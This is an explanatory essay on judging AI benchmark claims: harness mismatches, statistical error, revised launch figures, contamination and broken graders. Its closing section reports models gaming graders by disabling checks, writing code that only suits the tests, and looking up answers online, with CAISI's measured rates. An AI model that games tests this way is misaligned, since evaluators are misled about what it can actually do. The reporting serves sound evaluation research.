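The adapter's weakness is that each company designs its own memory features, so comparing adapter scores across companies means comparing each model together with its memory features. A customer choosing a product may want that comparison. No option is perfect for comparing the models alone, because even a common harness affects models differently. A model that tends to write its plans in its visible replies will lose less in the standard harness than one that keeps them private.

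Elsewhere in the Astra launch, OpenAI compared how often different companies' models misbehave while operating a computer. It ran them all in the same generic harness "for a fair comparison" and left out protections that its customers normally get.

ARC Prize now reports adapter results separately from standard ones. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%. In the standard harness, they scored 70.3% and 49.8%. Astra's lead was 2.5 points with the adapter and 20.5 points in the standard harness, partly because both adapter scores were at or near the maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, so a company claiming to have the best model on ARC-AGI-3 needs to say which harness it used.

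### The same test in an easier format

A test that is too easy can hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case from OpenAI's system card for o3. The card included results from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. This suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at practical virology.

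SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have had a ceiling at around 59%, for example because the remaining questions were faulty or far too hard. Such a ceiling would be a serious problem for a safety test, which is meant to detect when a dangerous ability improves from one model to the next.

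OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation because it came out after the system card. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. In the same card, OpenAI clearly explained that it had replaced the multiple-choice questions in another biology test, ProtocolQA, with open-ended ones.

Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Reed and colleagues used other sources to add the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the virology test, the human experts had taken a harder format than Gemini, so the two scores can't show which would do better on the same questions.

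### Prompts, tools and providers

Smaller choices in the setup can also add up to a large difference in scores. Epoch AI's tests showed that prompts and harnesses affected scores, but the choice of provider, the company that hosts the model, affected them most. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers. The model scored around 80% through the best provider and below 40% through two others.

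Problems with hosting providers tended to affect newer models more than established ones. Independent scores are therefore least reliable just after a launch, when most people are looking at them. The problem mainly affects models with downloadable weights, because many companies can host those. For any model, comparing scores from the same tester is safer than comparing scores from different testers. Even then, the comparison will be misleading if the tester used a good provider for one model and a bad one for the other.

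### Older cases

Companies were making mismatched comparisons well before ARC-AGI-3. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Google had let Gemini reason step by step and sampled 32 answers to each question. GPT-4's score came from a simpler method that put five example questions in the prompt. Google's technical report also gave Gemini's score with the simpler method, 83.7%, which was lower than GPT-4's.

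OpenAI did something similar the following year. Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that the company let GPT-4o reason step by step on MMLU but compared it with models that had not done so. GPT-4o scored 88.7% this way. With the same method as the other models, it scored 87.2%, which would still have put it first, but by a smaller margin.

The version of the rival model can matter as much as the testing method. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using scores from GPT-4's original release a year earlier. By then OpenAI had a better version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. Chan did not think Anthropic's choice was unreasonable, and from personal use still judged Opus slightly better overall.

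### Conditions to match

Some mismatches are harmless. If the higher-scoring model had the worse conditions, the claim that it is better becomes stronger. Otherwise, a reader comparing two scores should check that these conditions were the same:

- **Questions and grading:** Both models should have the same version of the test, in the same format, with the same scoring rule. In OpenAI's launch table, the Claude scores on BenchCAD come from a version with three modifications, which only a footnote mentions.
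- **Model version and safeguards:** The table's Fable scores on ExploitGym, a hacking test, are really from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.
- **Instructions:** On the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking for clean code without unnecessary test files. It resembles a message in Codex, so customers may get the same benefit, but a rival without it could be at a disadvantage.
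- **Memory and tools:** It matters whether the model could keep its reasoning, search its earlier work, browse the web or run code.
- **Reasoning effort:** Effort levels with the same name may not be equivalent across companies, so the cost or number of tokens per task is a useful second check.
- **Attempts:** Both models should get the same number of tries, and the tester should treat reruns the same way for both.
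- **Limits:** A cap on time, turns or spending can stop one model early and barely affect another.
- **Access:** A score obtained through the developer's own service may not match one from an outside host.

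## Whether a difference in scores is larger than chance

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. That lead of almost ten points is a difference of only four problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41, at one point each. OpenAI's scores are all multiples of 1/41, apart from one rounding error (83.0% instead of 82.9%), so Astra solved 40 problems and Fable 5.1 solved 36. On 41 different problems of the same difficulty, the gap might have been two problems or seven.

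### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would vary by chance if somebody repeated the test with similar questions. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, with one attempt at each, the formula is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Fable 5.1, the standard error is √(0.878 × 0.122/41), or about 5.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 78% to 98%. Intervals calculated this way contain the model's long-run score on similar questions about 95% of the time. Because n is under a square root, a test needs four times as many questions to halve the standard error.

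These formulas are standard in other sciences, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply them to language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, complained that AI companies tend to print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be luck. Two years later, OpenAI's launch table for Astra had no error bars, although the model's system card included 95% intervals for some of the jailbreak tests. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors.

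The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a test of school maths, are 250 problems, each asked in several languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller allowed for this dependence using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, the standard error tripled.

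### Comparing two models question by question

If all a reader has is two separate scores, the standard error of the difference between them is:

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Astra's standard error on Tier 4 is about 2.4 points, so the standard error of its lead over Fable 5.1 is about 5.7. The lead of 9.8 points is 1.7 times that, which is below the usual cut-off of 1.96.

A tester who has both models' answers to the same questions can do better. Some questions are hard for every model, so an unlucky selection of questions lowers both scores and partly cancels out in the difference. If r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions, the standard error becomes:

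SE of paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

When two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by question improves precision as much as doubling the number of questions, without any extra testing. Miller therefore asks developers to publish paired differences and correlations whenever they compare models.

OpenAI's table doesn't show which Tier 4 problems each model solved, but Astra failed only one, which leaves two possibilities. If Fable 5.1 failed that problem too, Astra solved four problems that Fable didn't, and Fable solved none that Astra didn't. If Fable solved it, the split is five to one. Between equally good models, each problem that only one of them solved is like a coin toss. Four tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time, and six tosses split at least as unevenly as five to one 22% of the time. (This is McNemar's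 test, which is safer than the formula above when the models disagree on so few questions.) The same calculation works for the other models in the row:

| Model | Problems solved, of 41 | Standard error | Chance of a gap from Astra this large if the models were equally good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 5.1 points | 13% to 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 5.9 points | 3% to 7% |
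| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 6.9 points | Under 1% |

Astra is almost certainly better than Opus 5 at this kind of problem and probably better than Sol. The result only weakly favours Astra over Fable 5.1. The test is too small, and now too easy for the best models, to show whether the two differ.

### How many questions a test needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can work out how large a gap it could detect. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ in 80% of cases, while wrongly declaring a difference between equal models in 5%:

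n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² measures how much the models' true difference varies from question to question, σ² is the randomness in each model's answers, and K is the number of attempts per question. With ω² at 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Miller gets 1/9 by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but that correlation gives 1/12, which would require about 730 questions. This correction hardly changes the practical advice.

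Many well-known tests are much smaller. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the smallest gap that Miller's method can reliably detect at that size is 13.2 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 points with ten. For a 41-question test with one attempt per question, the same assumptions give about 29 points. Scores near 100% vary less, so smaller gaps can be meaningful there, but not tiny ones. In the Astra launch table, six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. If we treat each score as a separate single run, the standard error of the 3.4-point gap between the top and bottom models is about 2.3 points, so the row gives little reason to rank any of them.

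Counting how many tests each model wins can mislead. In Miller's invented example, the model Dreadnought beats Galleon on two tests out of three, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5. Only the loss is larger than chance would explain, because that test has 5,000 questions.

### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

Chance affects a score in two ways. The test might happen to contain questions that suit the model, and the model might happen to answer better than usual on that run. Repeating each question reduces only the second kind of chance. Miller calculates that if the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one attempt, and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

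Turning down the model's randomness setting makes the score repeatable, since every run then gives the same answer, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate of the model's ability. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time can become one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time can become one it always gets wrong.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ reliably in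 benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which narrows the uncertainty intervals but requires more assumptions.

Buyers nearly always care about generalized accuracy, because they want to use the model on problems other than those 41. Benchmark accuracy matters when two runs of the same test on the same model give different results, as seems to have happened at the Astra launch.

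### The revisions to the Astra launch post

OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, withdrew it, and reposted it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. OpenAI first told Fortune that a bug in its publishing system had caused the withdrawal, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

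Five benchmarks had changed by about 5:20 p.m., and a copy of the post from September 5 shows that OpenAI had by then reversed most of the changes:

| Result | 2:23 p.m., September 3 | About 5:20 p.m. | September 5 | Who gained from the first change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Astra |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Sol |
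| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% | Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Astra |
| ExploitBench (June–August), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Sol |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Fable 5.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | Opus 5 |
| Coding (Terminal-Bench 4.0), Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | Astra |

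Fable 5.1's mathematics score was 83% on September 4, after partly recovering from an earlier drop. By September 10, OpenAI had also raised the older Claude Fable 5's score on the same test from 87.8% to 90.2%, a difference of one problem. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's result for that model was 88%.

Half of the eight changes in the table made Astra look better. Of the three that lasted, two raised Claude scores and the third raised Astra's by 0.2 points. A test would need about 60,000 questions, with one attempt at each, to have a standard error as small as 0.2 points. The changes don't look like a sustained effort to inflate Astra's results, but the versions most favorable to Astra were online on launch day, when the post probably had the most readers.

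The most misleading change lowered Fable 5.1's mathematics score from 36 problems to 32. A later revision raised it to 34. Astra's lead over a model with 32 would arise by chance only 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 13% to 22% for its lead over a model with 36. So for a few hours, until the later revision, the post seemed to contain good evidence that Astra was better than Fable at research mathematics.

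An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the saved version of the model, the harness and the run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. Noise could account for a drop of four problems. If Fable always solved 30 of the 41 problems, always failed one, and had an even chance on each of the other ten, its score would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 problems, or 3.9 percentage points, from run to run. Two runs would differ by four or more problems about 12% of the time.

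Noise explains why two runs differ, but not why OpenAI replaced one published score with another and then restored the first. OpenAI usually copies rivals' scores from published sources, so the 78% may have come from a different source or setting. Its explanation to Fortune didn't settle whether it did.

OpenAI's reasons for changing Sol's ExploitBench score are also hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, but said in a footnote to the launch post that the 5.5% resulted from a turn limit that customers wouldn't face. The choice of score makes little difference to the comparison with Astra. The test has only 20 vulnerabilities, so the standard error of Astra's lead is up to about 13 points, but Astra scored 39.0%, which is 27.5 points above even Sol's higher score.

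Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They told Forlini that a company can rerun tests under different conditions "in a very tight timeframe, and it's better for their marketing." They also complained that the system card had "barely any details" about the internal hallucination test and didn't give the number of items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a standard error. If the test had 50 items, Astra's lower rate, 4.2% against 12.2%, could easily be luck. If it had 1,000, chance would be an unlikely explanation for that difference, but also for Astra's rate falling to 2% that afternoon.

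Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores changed. He said the model version, settings, harness and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. When OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores in the system card on September 22, it came closer to this by marking the affected table and giving the reason. The card now lists Astra's HealthBench Professional score as 64.7, compared with 63.4 in the launch post.

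### The best of several runs

OpenAI reported Astra's highest score at any effort level. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do at its best, but picking the highest score also favors scores raised by chance.

Suppose a model does equally well at every effort level on a test, and its scores vary between runs around the same average with standard deviation σ. The highest of several scores will usually be above that average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected excess is 0.56σ for the best of two runs, 1.16σ for the best of five and 1.54σ for the best of ten. For the imagined Fable with ten coin-toss problems, reporting the best of five runs would add about 4.5 points, or almost two problems, with no improvement in the model. Similarly, if Meta's 27 private Llama versions on Chatbot Arena had all been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard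 deviations too high.

A reader who sees "pass@4" knows that the model had several attempts, but the best score from several whole runs looks like an ordinary single-attempt score.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores may be a small example of a difference due to chance. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort with the provider adapter. The published post gave 99.9%, which matches the result at high effort, the best-scoring of the six effort levels. The extra 1.3 points are probably luck, though they don't affect a comparison with Opus 5's 30.2%.

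The bias is negligible when one effort level is clearly better than the rest, because the best score nearly always comes from that level. It is also negligible when the test is large or the tester averages many runs at each level, because σ is then small. The bias can't add much to a score already close to 100%. It matters most on small tests where several effort levels perform about equally well and the lead is only a few points. If both models had the same number of runs and similar noise, the bias roughly cancels out. A developer that compares its own model's best run with a rival's score from a single setting gives itself an advantage.

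Long tables of results create a similar problem. If two equally good models took 40 unrelated tests, about two of the tests would show a "significant" difference at the 5% level by chance, and a company could headline its launch post with one that favoured its model.

A developer can avoid the bias by choosing the effort level on one set of questions and reporting the score from another. It can also publish the score at every level, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

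## Whether the test questions were leaked or faulty

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can raise a score by much more than luck can, and repeating the test doesn't reveal it, because the model repeats the memorized answers each time. Mistakes in the test more often lower scores than raise them, since models that solve a problem correctly lose the point if the answer key is wrong.

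### How test questions leak

Developers train models on large collections of web pages and code, which may include a public benchmark's files. Answers also spread through other pages, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) mentions academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues (public discussion threads about code). A model that can search the web may find these pages during the test, even if none of them was in its training data.

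Later in training, developers use curated sets of questions and answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that these sets can include material similar to benchmark questions, and that some developers may deliberately add test questions to rank higher on a leaderboard.

Test questions can leak in reworded form. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) reworded the test questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but kept every number and final answer. A model trained on the reworded versions has still seen the answers.

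Developers can also train on problems that resemble the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test questions themselves enter the training data. Benchmaxxing gives the model a real skill, but perhaps a narrower one than the score suggests. None of this requires bad faith. Bean and colleagues note that when many people try to improve on the same test, they end up with techniques that suit it.

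### Searching the training data and probing the model

The most direct check for leaked questions is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. The developer can delete any matches before training. The search misses paraphrases, translations and most discussions of the answers, and outsiders usually can't run it because companies keep their training data secret.

A tester can probe for memorisation with access only to the model. In one version, the tester hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. A model that supplies the exact option has probably seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes this test on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three supplied the hidden option much less often on newly generated questions than on three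 existing benchmarks. They still supplied it sometimes on the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. For instance, if the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, 30 is an easy guess.

Qin and colleagues used a stricter probe on four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued through the test in order, correctly answering questions that weren't in the prompt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it also reproduced a typo, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. By that rule, 96.3% of HumanEval counted as leaked for ERNIE and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

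To see how much the leaks were worth, Qin and colleagues marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first place among the four models to last. This penalty is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. Their figures allow a gentler comparison, between the questions that ERNIE recited and the rest:

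| Benchmark | Share of questions recited | Accuracy on recited questions | Accuracy on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 100% (only six problems) |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 92% | 86% |

ERNIE scored about six points higher on the maths questions it could recite, with little or no difference on the other two tests. It might have scored nearly as well without the leaks, or it might have trained on the remaining questions too but not recited them. The probe can't distinguish these cases. Because a model may not recite questions it trained on, one with no matches may still have trained on the test.

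The probe can also flag questions that weren't leaked. It flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models. That test is made of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can guess the other.

Another sign of a leak is an agent that states hidden grading rules. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, includes a task to write four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but when Qin and colleagues asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. A musician might guess the usual ranges, so this case proves little by itself. However, the model also stated apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. These counts,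 made by an AI judge, are approximate and don't show whether Astra had been exposed to the same material.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found that no detection method was consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

### Testing with new questions

Another approach is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether the score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using a new set of problems called GSM1k. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that has memorised answers instead of learning the maths should do worse on GSM1k.

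This method can miss training on similar problems, since practice on thousands of GSM8K-style questions would help with GSM1k too. A better check is to alter the tasks in ways that practice wouldn't prepare a model for. MaxxBench does this to 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE by changing each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues ran two current models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. If we treat the scores as independent, these drops are at least 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors, and a task-by-task comparison would probably make them clearer.

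DeepSWE's tasks, as Epoch AI notes, are written from scratch and never merged into the public projects, so leaked solutions are not the obvious explanation. Qin and colleagues suspect that the models are overfitted to familiar benchmarks. The two scores alone can't rule out the possibility that the altered tasks are just harder.

A tester can instead use material that appeared after the model's training data ends. Epoch AI does this with mathematics problems from Paul Erdős's list that were still open in August 2026. Seventeen of them have since been solved. As of October 29, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch AI had evaluated was June 2026, before any of the solutions existed. This rules out leaked answers if the developers' cutoff dates are right, but the models could still have read useful partial results. Later models may also train on the solutions, which would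 end this protection.

New material is also hard to match to the old for difficulty, which is the main problem with interpreting OpenAI's results on ExploitBench.

### Astra's two ExploitBench scores

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have affected the results, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026:

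| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 61.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | 73.0 points (67.0) |

Either contamination or harder questions could cause drops like these. OpenAI warns that some of the new vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%. Software makers also keep adding defences, which could make recent flaws harder to exploit than older ones.

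The drop can be written as a sum:

drop = M + D

Here M is the number of points lost because the model can no longer rely on memory, and D is the number lost because the new items are harder. Astra's two scores show only that M + D is 61. To separate the two, OpenAI would need a control for which M is zero, such as a model whose training ended before the vulnerabilities in the original test became public. If that model took both versions with the same tools and limits, its drop would estimate D. A drop of 40 points, for example, would leave about 21 of Astra's 61 points for contamination. Sol can't be the control because it may have learned from the same public material as Astra.

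An older model may be too weak to serve as a control, since a model that scores 5% on the original test can't fall by 40 points. Human experts who hadn't seen either set could take its place. OpenAI could also match each new vulnerability to an old one of similar difficulty, as GSM1k tries to do with maths problems. Even with a good control, Astra's perfect score makes the drops harder to compare, because if Astra found the original test easy, it might lose fewer points than a weaker model would on somewhat harder items.

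The new version supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol. Astra's lead was larger than on the original test, even using Sol's higher score. If the lead had come only from remembering old vulnerabilities, it should have mostly disappeared. A score of 39% is a much better guide than 100% to how Astra would do on recent Chrome vulnerabilities.

### Wrong answer keys and broken graders

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives three conditions for a passing score to support a capability claim. The test must match the intended work, the model must not have had access to the solution, and the grader must reject incorrect answers. A claim that a model *cannot* do something also needs a grader that accepts correct answers, and graders often reject them.

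Many problems in FrontierMath, the source of the Tier 4 problems on which Astra scored 97.6%, contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time Epoch AI released a new version on June 12, the figure had risen to 42%, with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and another 12 removed.

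Suppose a share b of a test's problems have wrong answer keys, spread evenly over easy and hard problems, and a model can solve a share C of the problems. Unless it hits on a wrong key by luck, its score will be:

S = C(1 − b)

With b at 42%, a perfect mathematician would score 58%, and a true gap of 30 points between two models would shrink to about 17. A score of 90% would be suspicious, because a model that solved the problems would rarely match the answer key's mistakes. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems, so the cap would have been about 62%. These caps may be too low, since some errors may not have caused correct answers to be marked wrong. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, as the formula predicts. Model rankings stayed similar. Astra's 97.6% comes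 from the corrected test, so it isn't suspicious on these grounds, although OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 problems from Python projects, had both faulty and leaked questions. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 existing problems and keeping the sound ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

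Its staff had picked out 138 problems that the o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the task description left out. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

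About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

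OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the solutions and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to test what they remembered. All three recited material from some of the tasks, though the published examples vary in strength. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced details of the task and its fix, which is hard to explain unless it had trained on them. Opus recited a comment and some code that the fix had deleted, which it could have learned from the earlier version of the software without seeing the solution. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so it is unclear how much the leaks raised scores. OpenAI was probably still right to drop the test, since a model near the cap could improve mainly by knowing things that weren't in the task.

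OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task that asks for one space when the hidden test expects two.

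The cap is harder to calculate here because some of the faults help models. The engineers who reviewed the tasks marked 34.1% as broken, but in 9.4% of all tasks the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The remaining broken tasks, about 25% of the total, had faults that tend to block correct work, which puts the cap at roughly 75%. The best score was higher than that. Models may have guessed some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, and they may have memorized or copied solutions. A rise from 75% to 80% on this test is therefore weak evidence of better programming.

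### Private test sets

Keeping the questions secret is the surest way to prevent leaks. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language and translation skills, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions. Its designers accept that this makes results harder to reproduce, but point out that contamination "cannot be undone" even if detected.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, so only Epoch AI or the few others with access could reveal most of the errors. Anyone can inspect the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's audit of the whole public set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

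A private test can also leak when the tester sends its questions to a developer's servers. Comparing scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty can help detect contamination. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers keep a private set of questions in reserve.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that publishing a test's questions makes it less valid, whereas publishing its procedures makes it more valid. In their model, a question's power to tell models apart is:

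d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

The function φ is largest when the question's difficulty θ equals the ability c of the best models. The variable z measures, from 0 to 1, how much the question has leaked or developers have trained towards it. A question is therefore useless if everyone has seen it, and nearly useless if it is far too easy. Esposito and Zhang propose secret pools of questions with published procedures and independent governance. These would be expensive, because the owners would have to keep replacing questions, and few experts can write ones that are hard enough for the best models.

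For benchmarks that stay public, OpenAI suggests password-protecting the files and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that help developers find test material and remove it from their training data. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them and people who copy the questions elsewhere also copy the string. Owners of private tests could publish questions after replacing them. Outsiders could then check past scores without seeing the current test.

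## Whether the model solved the tasks or cheated

A model can score points without doing the task, even when nobody has leaked the questions and the answer key is right. For example, if the task is to fix a bug and the grader runs a set of tests on the repaired program, a model may pass by removing the failing check without fixing anything. Hamin and Edelman, writing in December 2025 for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, call this evaluation cheating. They define it as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wants a task to measure and how the task works, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

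The bug example is a case of grader gaming, where the model passes the automatic grader without doing what the task's writer wanted. A model can also cheat by finding the answer during the test, such as on the web or in a file left in the test environment. CAISI calls this "solution contamination", a confusing name because it doesn't involve training data. CAISI points out that it can happen even on questions newer than the model.

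Cheating is usually easier to catch than contamination. A memorised answer looks like any other answer, but a model that cheats normally has to take some action, such as opening a web page or editing a file, that will appear in the transcript (the full record of a run).

CAISI's definition of cheating doesn't depend on whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement, and that loopholes also disadvantage models that follow the spirit of the instructions. Other testers define cheating slightly differently, so their cheating rates aren't directly comparable.

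### How often models cheat

CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people confirmed each success that it reported:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs solved by cheating (lower bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
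| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (software vulnerabilities) | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These averages combine models with different rates of cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, both cases of looking up later code came from OpenAI's o3, and all five cases in the third row came from its o4-mini. Each model attempted 498 tasks, so the cheating that CAISI found added at most 0.4 percentage points to o3's score and one point to o4-mini's. Both are less than the standard error on a test of this size. The models were fairly old, with none newer than GPT-5.

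Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and none of the guesses was right.

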